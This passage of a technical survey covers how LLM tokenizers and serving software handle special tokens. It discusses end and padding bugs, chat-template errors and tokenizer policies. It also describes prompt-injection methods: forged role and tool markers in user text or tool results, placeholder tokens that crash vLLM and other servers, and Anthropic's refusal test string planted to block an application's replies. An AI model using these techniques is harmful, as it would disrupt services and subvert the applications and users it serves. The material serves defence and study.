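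A model can still end its replies when its padding and end tokens share an ID. In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 asked about a published model whose training recipe appeared to use the end token as padding and skip it in the loss. The model still seemed to end its turns correctly. It may have learned to do so before this training, or its developers may have changed the recipe. The first explanation is plausible because skipping the end token removes the training signal for producing it, but the slight pressure against it from other positions may be too weak to undo what the model had already learned.

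In the current TRL documentation, the end token is still the default padding token. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the software labels padding positions −100. If it identifies those positions by location rather than by token ID, the real end token keeps its label and can safely share an ID with the padding.

### A repair that caused a new failure

Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, had two stopping failures, and the fix for the first caused the second. Microsoft released it with a tokenizer that used the end-of-text token to begin, end and pad text. Daniel and Michael Han (2025) pointed out in *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* that chat replies should end with the im_end token instead. Because the software didn't treat im_end as the end, both im_end and the end-of-text token could appear as visible text after an answer. Willison had noticed stray im_end tokens in Phi-4's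 replies before learning the cause (*Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*).

The tokenizer's settings caused those stray markers, so correcting a file was enough to remove them. Padding was a separate problem that would appear only when someone fine-tuned the model further. The Hans suggested using one of Phi-4's untrained tokens for padding.

gugarosa, in *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, explains for Microsoft that these dummy tokens only filled the vocabulary up to a multiple of 64, which made the model run faster, and that developers could use them for later functions. Padding is an unusually safe use for one, because the model never has to write the token and the software normally hides it from the model's attention.

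One user in the discussion asked whether changing the end token could make the model stop too early or write incoherent text. gugarosa replied that Microsoft was testing for this before accepting the change. The model had been fine-tuned with im_end, but it had also learned something about the end-of-text token in pretraining. Microsoft then accepted the change. In Microsoft's *generation_config.json*, the beginning, end and padding tokens have different IDs (100257, 100265 and 100349).

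According to a later change request on Hugging Face, Phi-4 sometimes gave a correct answer and then continued with unrelated text until it reached the length limit. This happened because the software now stopped only at im_end, and no longer at the old end-of-text token. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", the model gave end-of-text a probability of 0.72 and im_end 0.27. The model had therefore learned to end the answer there, but when the software always picked the most likely token, it picked end-of-text and kept generating.

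The person who reported the problem got the same result with two versions of Hugging Face's library and two of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, so a fault in one program is unlikely. The proposed remedy is to list both tokens as end tokens, which requires no training. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model a new way to end a reply without removing the old one, and short answers in particular still tended to end the old way. A developer who moves a control meaning to another token should therefore check that the model has stopped using the old one.

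### Templates that insert the wrong markers

The template can also add an end token where it doesn't belong. In *Why is EOS token added at the end of chat template?*, users of Phi-3, an earlier Microsoft model, discuss a template that put the end-of-text token after the prompt, before the model had replied. One user found that if the same token also served as padding, a check in the generation software treated the prompt as padded on the right, whichever side had been chosen. Microsoft removed the token from the template, saying it was intended only for fine-tuning.

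A similar mistake affects the token that begins a text. Han reports that some Llama 3 training examples began with two of these tokens, because the template and the tokenizer each added one. Prompts in later use had only one, and Han says this mismatch made the model less accurate. Han's software, Unsloth, removes the duplicate automatically, and a contributor added a warning about it to llama.cpp, another program for running models. A developer who reads only the template's text could miss the extra token, so developers need to check the final list of token IDs.

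Llama 3 had another problem when developers fine-tuned its base version with the instruction-tuned version's template. The template uses markers that the base model had never learned, including those for role names and the end of a turn, and some of their vectors were zero. According to Han, training with them could produce invalid gradients, which would ruin the run.

Unsloth replaces the untrained vectors with the average of the trained ones. Including the untrained vectors, which are zeros, would make the average too short, by about 8% if they made up 10,000 of 128,256 vectors. Developers can also avoid the problem by using the template with the instruction-tuned model, or by training the token vectors and the output layer along with everything else.

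### Ordinary text that contains a marker

In those cases, the developer's own settings produced the wrong tokens. Text from users and documents can also produce them. Karpathy warned about this in 2024, comparing it to SQL injection. Willison demonstrated the problem with Phi-3-mini. Its tokenizer turned the typed marker for an assistant's turn into the reserved token unless an option split the marker into six ordinary tokens.

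Most reported accidents involve text that spells out a marker, although StarCoder2's tokenizer also turns a rare byte into its end-of-text token. Some failures came from checks meant to stop such text from being read as a control token. A question-answering tool in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, stopped with an error when its text contained a special token. According to *Add allowed and disallowed special arguments to BaseOpenAI*, the failure occurred while the library was counting tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer, which raises an error on such text unless the developer specifies how to handle it. The chat class used by the tool had no setting for this, so the fix added settings that let developers have the marker read as ordinary text.

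This error protected the model from a forged marker but stopped it from answering the question. If the text came from a document, the person asking might not know it contained a marker.

Rejecting input that contains special tokens has also caused failures on a hosted service. In *Failed to generate output due to special tokens in the input*, a developer reports that OpenAI's API began rejecting requests that had worked a few days earlier. The developer couldn't control the input, and the error message didn't identify the token at fault. Another user had seen the same error but could only guess at the cause. The thread contains no explanation from OpenAI, so it is unclear which text triggered the error or whether the check was new.

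These failures have little to do with what a model learned. The LangChain failure happened before the text reached the model, and the input caused the OpenAI failure, according to OpenAI's message. Fine-tuning could still make such failures more likely if a developer gave a control meaning to a string that users often type and then added that string to a list of forbidden tokens.

### Text that crashed serving software

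Some serving programs themselves act on special tokens in the input. This is a particular risk for models that read images, because the prompt contains placeholder tokens that show where each image belongs. At the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, Ding, Xu and colleagues reported in *Token Injection* that plain text containing special tokens could crash several of these programs. A single request crashed vLLM and Ollama, while TensorRT-LLM failed on its second.

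A crash can affect people who never sent the text that caused it, since one running copy of a model may serve hundreds of users. The whole engine stopped in some programs, while only the sender lost service in others. Ding and colleagues list hosted services from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others among the affected platforms. They then searched for ways to read or change other users' conversations and found none, but they had tested only from outside and think more detailed research is needed.

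The slides list the problem as fixed at vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft. The developers of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's serving program had not responded. MLX's developers did not consider it a vulnerability, and Meta classed it as a failure that could affect only the sender who triggered it.

According to GitLab's public security notice *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), vLLM mistook text for an image or video placeholder, looked for data that the request didn't contain, and crashed with an uncaught error. The notice rates the severity at 6.5 out of 10, lists every version from 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0 as affected, and advises users to upgrade. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), published on 12 May 2026, gives the same range. This range is hard to reconcile with the "fixed" status in the 2025 slides. An earlier repair may have been incomplete, or it may have reached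 users only with version 0.20.0.

vLLM had already had a related fault that slowed it down instead of crashing it. OSV's *CVE-2025-46560* describes how the program replaced each image or audio placeholder with a longer series of tokens. It did this so inefficiently that the work grew with the square of the input's length, which means that doubling the length took about four times as much work. An attacker could use this to exhaust the server's resources. The fault affected versions from 0.8.0 and ended with version 0.8.5.

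In the vLLM crash, the faulty code ran while the program was preparing the input, so fine-tuning could not have prevented it. The program must either check that the data exist before looking them up or keep untrusted text from producing the placeholder's ID. Ding and colleagues found that almost no open models have the tokenizer's protection against such text enabled, and that the serving software fails to start when it is.

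### Reasoning tags that software misreads

Serving software also looks for markers in what a model writes. Reasoning models put their reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, which the software uses to separate it from the answer. The original template for GLM-4-MoE looked only for the closing tag. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a corrected version that requires both tags, because the original could split the text in the wrong place if the model wrote only one. An answer that explained how reasoning tags work might cause the same mistake.

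A rule requiring both tags can repair one model's output but break another's. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, normally produces replies with only the closing tag. *Behavior of think Tag in QwQ-32B Model Responses* explains that the template already includes the opening tag in the prompt to make sure the model starts by reasoning. The reply is correct, but software that expects both tags may fail to find the end of the reasoning. The software therefore has to account for which tag the template supplies.

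Both reports concern tags in the model's own messages. A tag that a user typed could cut off a reply if the software searched the whole conversation for it, but neither report describes such a case.

### Typed switches that stay in force

The Qwen3 model itself interprets `/think` and `/no_think` flags in the user's text. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* states that the flags work in both system and user messages. Because the model follows the latest flag, one in an early message can affect later replies. If a pasted file path changed the mode by accident, the effect might not become noticeable until several messages later.

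Developers can prevent some of these mode switches with Qwen3's template setting. According to Qwen, the setting can strictly turn reasoning off, and the flags users type switch modes only when the setting allows reasoning. An application can therefore stop users from turning reasoning on, but the setting gives it no equally firm way to stop them from turning reasoning off. Qwen designed the flags for users, so the model is working as intended when it switches modes in response to one. The documentation describes deliberate use and gives no count of accidental switches.

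### Anthropic's refusal test string

Anthropic's experience shows that even a very unusual string can cause trouble once people know it. Classifiers stop Claude's reply partway through when they detect a possible policy violation. Developers need to test that their applications handle this, preferably without writing a harmful request, so an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave them a long test string that made Claude refuse.

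In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette explains how anyone could use the string to disable an application. The string worked in any text that Claude read, including a document, a tool result or another user's message in a shared chat. Many applications resend the stored conversation with each new message, so one copy of the string could block every later reply until someone removed it. Frichette cites a report of malware that used the technique.

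Anthropic notes that a refusal arrives as a successful response with a stop-reason code, so a developer who monitors only errors will miss it. The application has to check for that code and then either remove or rewrite the message responsible, or clear the conversation. Frichette also recommended filtering the string out of untrusted text. This was practical because the string was fixed and had no ordinary use, whereas a filter for something like `/think` would also alter harmless file paths.

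The string could also have caused accidents, since a developer who asked Claude for help with the documentation page would have given it the string too. Frichette regards this as a risk in how applications handle untrusted text, not as a vulnerability in Claude. Neither Frichette nor Anthropic says whether the model had learned the string or other software recognised it, so the case can't be counted as a side effect of fine-tuning.

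Anthropic has since changed the service, and as of May 2026 the string no longer has this effect. The current documentation doesn't offer a replacement. A provider can withdraw a trigger on a hosted service for everyone at once, which isn't possible for a meaning stored in a model's published weights.

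## Tokenizer design practice and what surveys of it show

Several of the failures in deployed software came from settings that ship with a model, such as which strings the tokenizer recognises and what it does when a user types one. The model's developer chooses these settings, and anyone who fine-tunes the model later usually inherits them.

### The four methods compared

| Method | Cost | Compatibility | Accidental collision | Imitation |
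|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a reserved token | Vocabulary entries set aside in advance | Good, since IDs and vocabulary size stay the same | Rare, unless text spells out the marker | Typed markers work unless the software blocks the ID |
| Overwrite a text token | The old string needs more tokens | Every program must use the edited tokenizer | Rare if the old string is gone, common if it remains | Same as a reserved token |
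| Use an ordinary string | Often several tokens per use | Best, since any service that accepts text will do | Depends on how common the string is | Anyone can type it, and there is no ID to block |
| Add a new token | Larger vector tables and suitable starting vectors | Model and tokenizer files must change together | Rare, unless text spells out the marker | Same as a reserved token |

Three of the four methods, using reserved, overwritten or new tokens, are equally exposed to imitation because each token becomes an ID with a marker string attached. An attacker's chances depend mostly on how the software treats that string. The choice of token matters more for compatibility and the resources needed.

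The library described in Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* puts new tokens at the end of the vocabulary, and the developer has to enlarge the model's vector table to match. If another program loads the new model with the old tokenizer, the tokenizer splits the marker into ordinary tokens and the signal may fail. The same mistake is worse with an overwritten token, because the old tokenizer has the right number of entries and nothing looks wrong, but it would turn a word such as "catching" into the control token.

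### What developers set aside

Qwen-7B has the most explicit policy. Its chat version uses three control tokens, and Qwen lets developers use the 205 spare ones as they wish. The tokens already in use have fixed meanings and "should not be used otherwise". For instance, Qwen advises against using the end-of-document token to end a sentence, unless a sentence ending is also a document ending in the developer's application.

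Qwen makes an exception for padding and allows any known token, because in theory the model never processes padding. Although this holds for the model, Han's example shows that training software can still confuse padding with a real end token and skip both.

The first versions of Qwen's tokenizer gave the control tokens the IDs immediately after the last ordinary token. If someone had added 1,000 ordinary tokens, the end-of-document token would have moved from 151643 to 152643, and its old ID would have been assigned to a new ordinary token. The model would then have treated that token's text as the end of a document. A later version gives the control tokens fixed IDs and skips any added token whose ID is already taken.

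Since Qwen2.5, the whole model family has shared one vocabulary, and Qwen's list of 22 control tokens no longer includes numbered spares. A text-only model now has eleven vision tokens it doesn't use. These tokens have fixed meanings elsewhere in the family, and some serving programs treat such tokens as image placeholders, so a developer who wants a new signal may mistake them for free tokens.

Google's Gemma models have 99 unused tokens for custom fine-tuning, according to Gemma's *Tokenizer*. The developer assigns a string to one of them when loading the tokenizer, which then converts that string to the token's existing ID, so the vocabulary doesn't grow. Hugging Face's software may not do this automatically. In the forum thread *Change Gemma tokenizer unused token*, a user reports that the usual function for adding a token appended a new entry instead of using one of the existing unused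 tokens.

PyTorch's *Llama3Tokenizer* accepts a list of marker strings and their IDs. If the developer doesn't provide one, it uses Llama 3's standard markers and IDs. An older PyTorch tokenizer fills the unused slots with numbered reserved tokens.

Mistral relies more on keeping markers out of text. Mistral AI says it introduced control tokens with the second version of its tokenizer, along with function calling. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* argues that they save tokens and make models more robust against prompt injection, because they exist only as IDs and users cannot type them. They also avoid a problem at token boundaries because they always stay whole. A model that has always read "https" as one token may struggle with "http" followed by "s", and a marker made of ordinary characters can merge with its neighbours in the same way.

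### Whether spare tokens are wasteful and unsafe

Langlais and colleagues recycled text tokens because they consider spare tokens wasteful and a security risk. The waste is small in most of these vocabularies. Qwen-7B's 205 spare tokens are 0.14% of its vocabulary, and Gemma's 99 are 0.04% of its 256,000 entries. Jamba's 1,542 untrained special tokens are harder to justify, at 2.4% of its vocabulary. Waste matters more in very small models like the ones Langlais and colleagues built, because token vectors take up a larger share of the parameters.

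Land and Bartolo say that spare tokens let developers fine-tune a model without changing its tokenizer. Recycling existing tokens also leaves the tokenizer unchanged, but it takes those tokens away from ordinary text. Langlais and colleagues could choose tokens that rarely appeared in their own training data. A developer working with someone else's model often has no access to the model's training data and would need an audit to find suitable tokens.

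The security objection to reserving unused special tokens is partly right. Land and Bartolo found that the number of under-trained tokens in a model depends partly on how many unused special tokens its tokenizer accepts as typed text. Anyone who knows the name of such a token can give the model an input it has never learned to handle. Giving existing tokens new control meanings avoids leaving these unused tokens in the vocabulary.

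Recycling doesn't protect the tokens that are in use. A recycled token still has a marker string, and if the tokenizer converts that string wherever it occurs, an attacker can forge it just as easily. Blocking markers in typed text would protect every control token in use and make the unused ones unreachable. The injection risk is therefore a stronger reason to change how the software parses text than to prefer recycling.

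### Accept, encode as text, or raise an error

When ordinary input contains the characters of a marker, a tokenizer can convert them to the control token, encode them as text, or stop with an error. In OpenAI's tiktoken library, the `allowed_special` setting lists the markers that become control tokens, and `disallowed_special` lists those that cause an error. The tokenizer encodes markers on neither list as text.

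| Allowed markers | Disallowed markers | What a typed marker does |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Causes an error |
| None | None | Becomes ordinary text |
| All | None | Becomes the control token |

By default, GeneNetwork's copy of tiktoken raises an error when the input contains a special token's marker. MaxText, a library for training language models, documents the other two options, which are to encode the marker as ordinary text or convert it to the special token. Developers can also choose the behavior separately for each marker. In one of Qwen's examples, the tokenizer encodes a spare token's marker as text but converts the end-of-document marker that follows it.

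An error is the safest choice for the model, but it can make a tool useless for anyone whose work involves these markers. *Disallowed special token found* describes a user learning about language models whose Sourcegraph coding tool rejected files because they contained the markers. The reply in the thread was that this was a deliberate guardrail against prompt injection and that the user couldn't turn it off. As with the LangChain and OpenAI errors, the check treated text about markers the same way as an attack.

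Encoding the marker as text avoids this, and Yang and colleagues found that it helped models answer questions about quoted markers. But the application has to insert the real markers separately. A later version of PyTorch's tokenizer code encodes every typed marker as ordinary text, and a comment warns developers to use the function only on strings without special tokens. If a developer passed a finished conversation to the function as one string, it would split the real markers along with any forged ones, and the model would get none of the boundaries it was trained on.

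Hugging Face's `split_special_tokens` option makes the tokenizer split typed markers into ordinary tokens. It is off by default, so typed markers become control tokens unless the developer turns it on.

### How Qwen-7B came to accept markers

Qwen-7B has used all three policies. Its first tokenizer encoded every marker in the input as ordinary text to prevent injection attacks, according to a note in the code. yangapku's *update cpu support, readme and convert_tokens_to_string* replaced the function that did this with tiktoken's general one, which made the tokenizer raise an error by default. The new instructions for developers stated that "our tokenizer rejects attacks" and explained how to turn the check off.

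A further change, Qwen's *refactor tokenization and update readme*, made the tokenizer convert all known markers to control tokens. The instructions now state that "The default behavior now has injection attack prevention off." Qwen says it made the change for compatibility. It still calls the original policy of encoding markers as text "the correct one", but says the policy conflicted with "(albeit unsafe) practice in the community" and gave developers an extra step when they reused existing code. Qwen's explanation doesn't mention the period when the default was to raise an error.

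Qwen gave up the safer default because other software relied on the tokenizer converting markers inside a string, not because safe parsing had made the model worse. Developers can restore the original behaviour by passing an empty list of allowed markers.

In the same change, Qwen edited the function that builds conversations for the chat model so that it encodes role names and message text with no markers allowed, and inserts the real markers as IDs. Applications that used this function could still handle a user's quoted marker safely, but those that passed the whole conversation to the tokenizer as a string could not, unless their developers changed the setting.

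Qwen also renamed the spare tokens. The old names were a word and a number in angle brackets, much like an HTML tag, and the new ones added vertical bars to make them less likely to occur in ordinary text. The change only became important once the tokenizer accepted typed markers by default.

### A census of 400 chat models

Hugging Face's splitting option, even when turned on, may miss the markers that matter most to an agent. To measure how often this happens, Zhan and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. Many of these models share a tokenizer, so the sample contained 67 distinct configurations.

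For each configuration, they encoded the text of every added token with the option off and then on. If the text remained a single token both times, the option had no effect on it. They then checked that the token could reach the model from inside a message, and left out tokens that the template inserts anyway. The count is a lower bound because an attacker could still add an extra copy of an excluded token.

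In 33 of the 67 configurations, the option missed at least one reachable tool marker or reasoning tag. These configurations cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64%. The number of missed tokens ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. In four models, the option also missed a marker for a message's role. The next table shows the results for several well-known families.

| Models | Added tokens the option misses | Of these, tool markers and reasoning tags |
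|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 14 | 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss | 0 | 0 |

The option doesn't apply to these tokens because their configurations don't declare them special. Developers may leave them undeclared because software often removes special tokens from a model's output, and an agent's software needs the tool-call tags to determine which tool to run. A developer who leaves the tags undeclared keeps them in the output but, perhaps unknowingly, also exempts them from splitting in the input. Separate settings for input and output would avoid this conflict.

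The total includes reasoning tags, so it doesn't show how many of the 33 configurations miss the markers around tool results. The risks differ because a forged reasoning tag and a forged tool result would have different effects.

The census covers what the option could protect. Llama's clean result, for example, means only that a developer who turns the option on will get full coverage. Actual protection is probably rarer, since Ding and colleagues found almost no open models with the option enabled. When Zhan and colleagues put six markers into user messages and tool results on vLLM 0.11.0, all six reached the model as control tokens.

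### Encoding untrusted text safely

The tokenizer copy that Zhan and colleagues used to block reserved IDs also works for markers that aren't declared special. The software encodes the tool result with the copy and the trusted text before and after it with the normal tokenizer, then joins the three lists of IDs in order. It has to pass the joined list directly to the model, because converting it back to a string and tokenizing it again would turn the forged markers into control tokens.

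Zhan and colleagues found that calling only the byte-merging part of the tokenizer, which seems simpler, skips steps that prepare the text. This method dropped leading spaces, lost some accents and returned nothing for emoji. A developer who tested only the markers would not notice, because the markers consist of plain characters that the method handles correctly.

Kimi-K2's tool markers have IDs inside the ordinary vocabulary, so removing them from the list doesn't prevent the merging step from producing them. For such models, Zhan and colleagues consider every way to divide the text into tokens, discard those that use a reserved ID, and choose one with the fewest tokens from the rest. At least one always remains, because the vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible byte values.

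The separate encoder requires no training and, unlike a filter that deletes markers, doesn't change the text. But Zhan and colleagues' comparison of completed tasks was too small to rule out a modest drop in task completion, because it could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. The encoder also leaves in place ordinary tokens that the model treats like markers, so an attacker can use those instead.

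### Checks before training and release

Land and Bartolo recommend that developers prepare text in the same way for training the tokenizer, training the model and serving users. They single out carriage returns, which end lines in Windows files, and special tokens that appear as plain text. In GPT-2, for example, the tokens for tabs and carriage returns appear untrained, probably because an earlier step had removed those characters from the training data, although users still type them.

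To handle special tokens consistently, a tokenizer could either convert typed markers to control tokens everywhere or encode them as ordinary text everywhere. Encoding them as text is safer, because programming guides that quote a marker then can't give the control token accidental associations. Such guides probably gave the mask token associations of this kind.

Land and Bartolo's other recommendations concern the vocabulary:

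- Train the tokenizer on text that is representative of the model's training data.
- Decode and re-encode the whole vocabulary to find tokens that no text can produce.
- Look for under-trained tokens after a small test run, before training the full model.

They also suggest researching ways to limit how much a single document can contribute to the tokenizer's merges. Such a limit might have prevented the StarCoder2 tokens made from one long variable name.

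These checks find tokens that are unreachable or poorly trained. A token can pass all of them and still be dangerous to overload, because users can type it. Zhan and colleagues' experiment included checks that would help with this, confirming that each prompt decoded to the intended text, that the untrusted part contained reserved IDs only when it was supposed to, and that the surrounding tokens stayed the same. A developer could place tool and role markers in every field of a finished application that a user or tool can fill, then run similar checks on the IDs that reach the model. Zhan and colleagues also ask researchers to report token IDs alongside the text of an attack.

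### Marking the source outside the text

Since attackers can imitate markers even when the software blocks reserved IDs, another approach is to supply the source separately, by adding it to the input vectors:

x_t = e(i_t) + r(s_t)

Here e(i_t) is the usual input vector of the token at position t, and r(s_t) is a learned vector for its source, such as the user or a tool. An attacker who writes a tool result chooses the tokens but not s_t. A forged user marker would therefore still carry the vector for tool text, however the tokenizer encoded it.

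Two of the methods that Zhan and colleagues cite separate sources in the input vectors: instructional segment embedding adds a vector, while ASIDE rotates the vectors of untrusted text. Wang and colleagues mark the boundaries between roles in the position numbers. A patent granted to the company Preamble in 2024 describes using incompatible sets of tokens for trusted and untrusted text. If that required a full second set of input vectors, a model with Qwen3's vocabulary would need 151,669 more.

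These methods require training because the model has to learn what the source information means. In ordinary conversations the source vector and the markers always agree, so the training data would also need cases where they conflict, such as Edelman and colleagues' imitated markers.

The evidence includes a direct test with forged markers for only one of these methods, ASIDE. ASIDE stopped nearly all of Yang and colleagues' attacks, but they did not test an attacker who adapted to it. Zhan and colleagues cite the segment embeddings, position numbers and separate token sets but do not test them.

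They suggest applying their comparison to StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, three defences that train a model to ignore instructions inside data, but they did not run it. The test would send each model the same forged text twice, once with the control markers encoded as reserved IDs and once as ordinary tokens. If a defended model resisted the ordinary tokens but still obeyed the reserved IDs, its training would have taught it to ignore text that looks like an attack without weakening the control token's effect.

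Source marking also depends on correct labels. When a user pastes an email into a message, the software labels the whole message as user text, including any instructions the email's author hid in it. Detectors that read the model's internal activity have the same limit, because they compare the source indicated by that activity with the source the software recorded.
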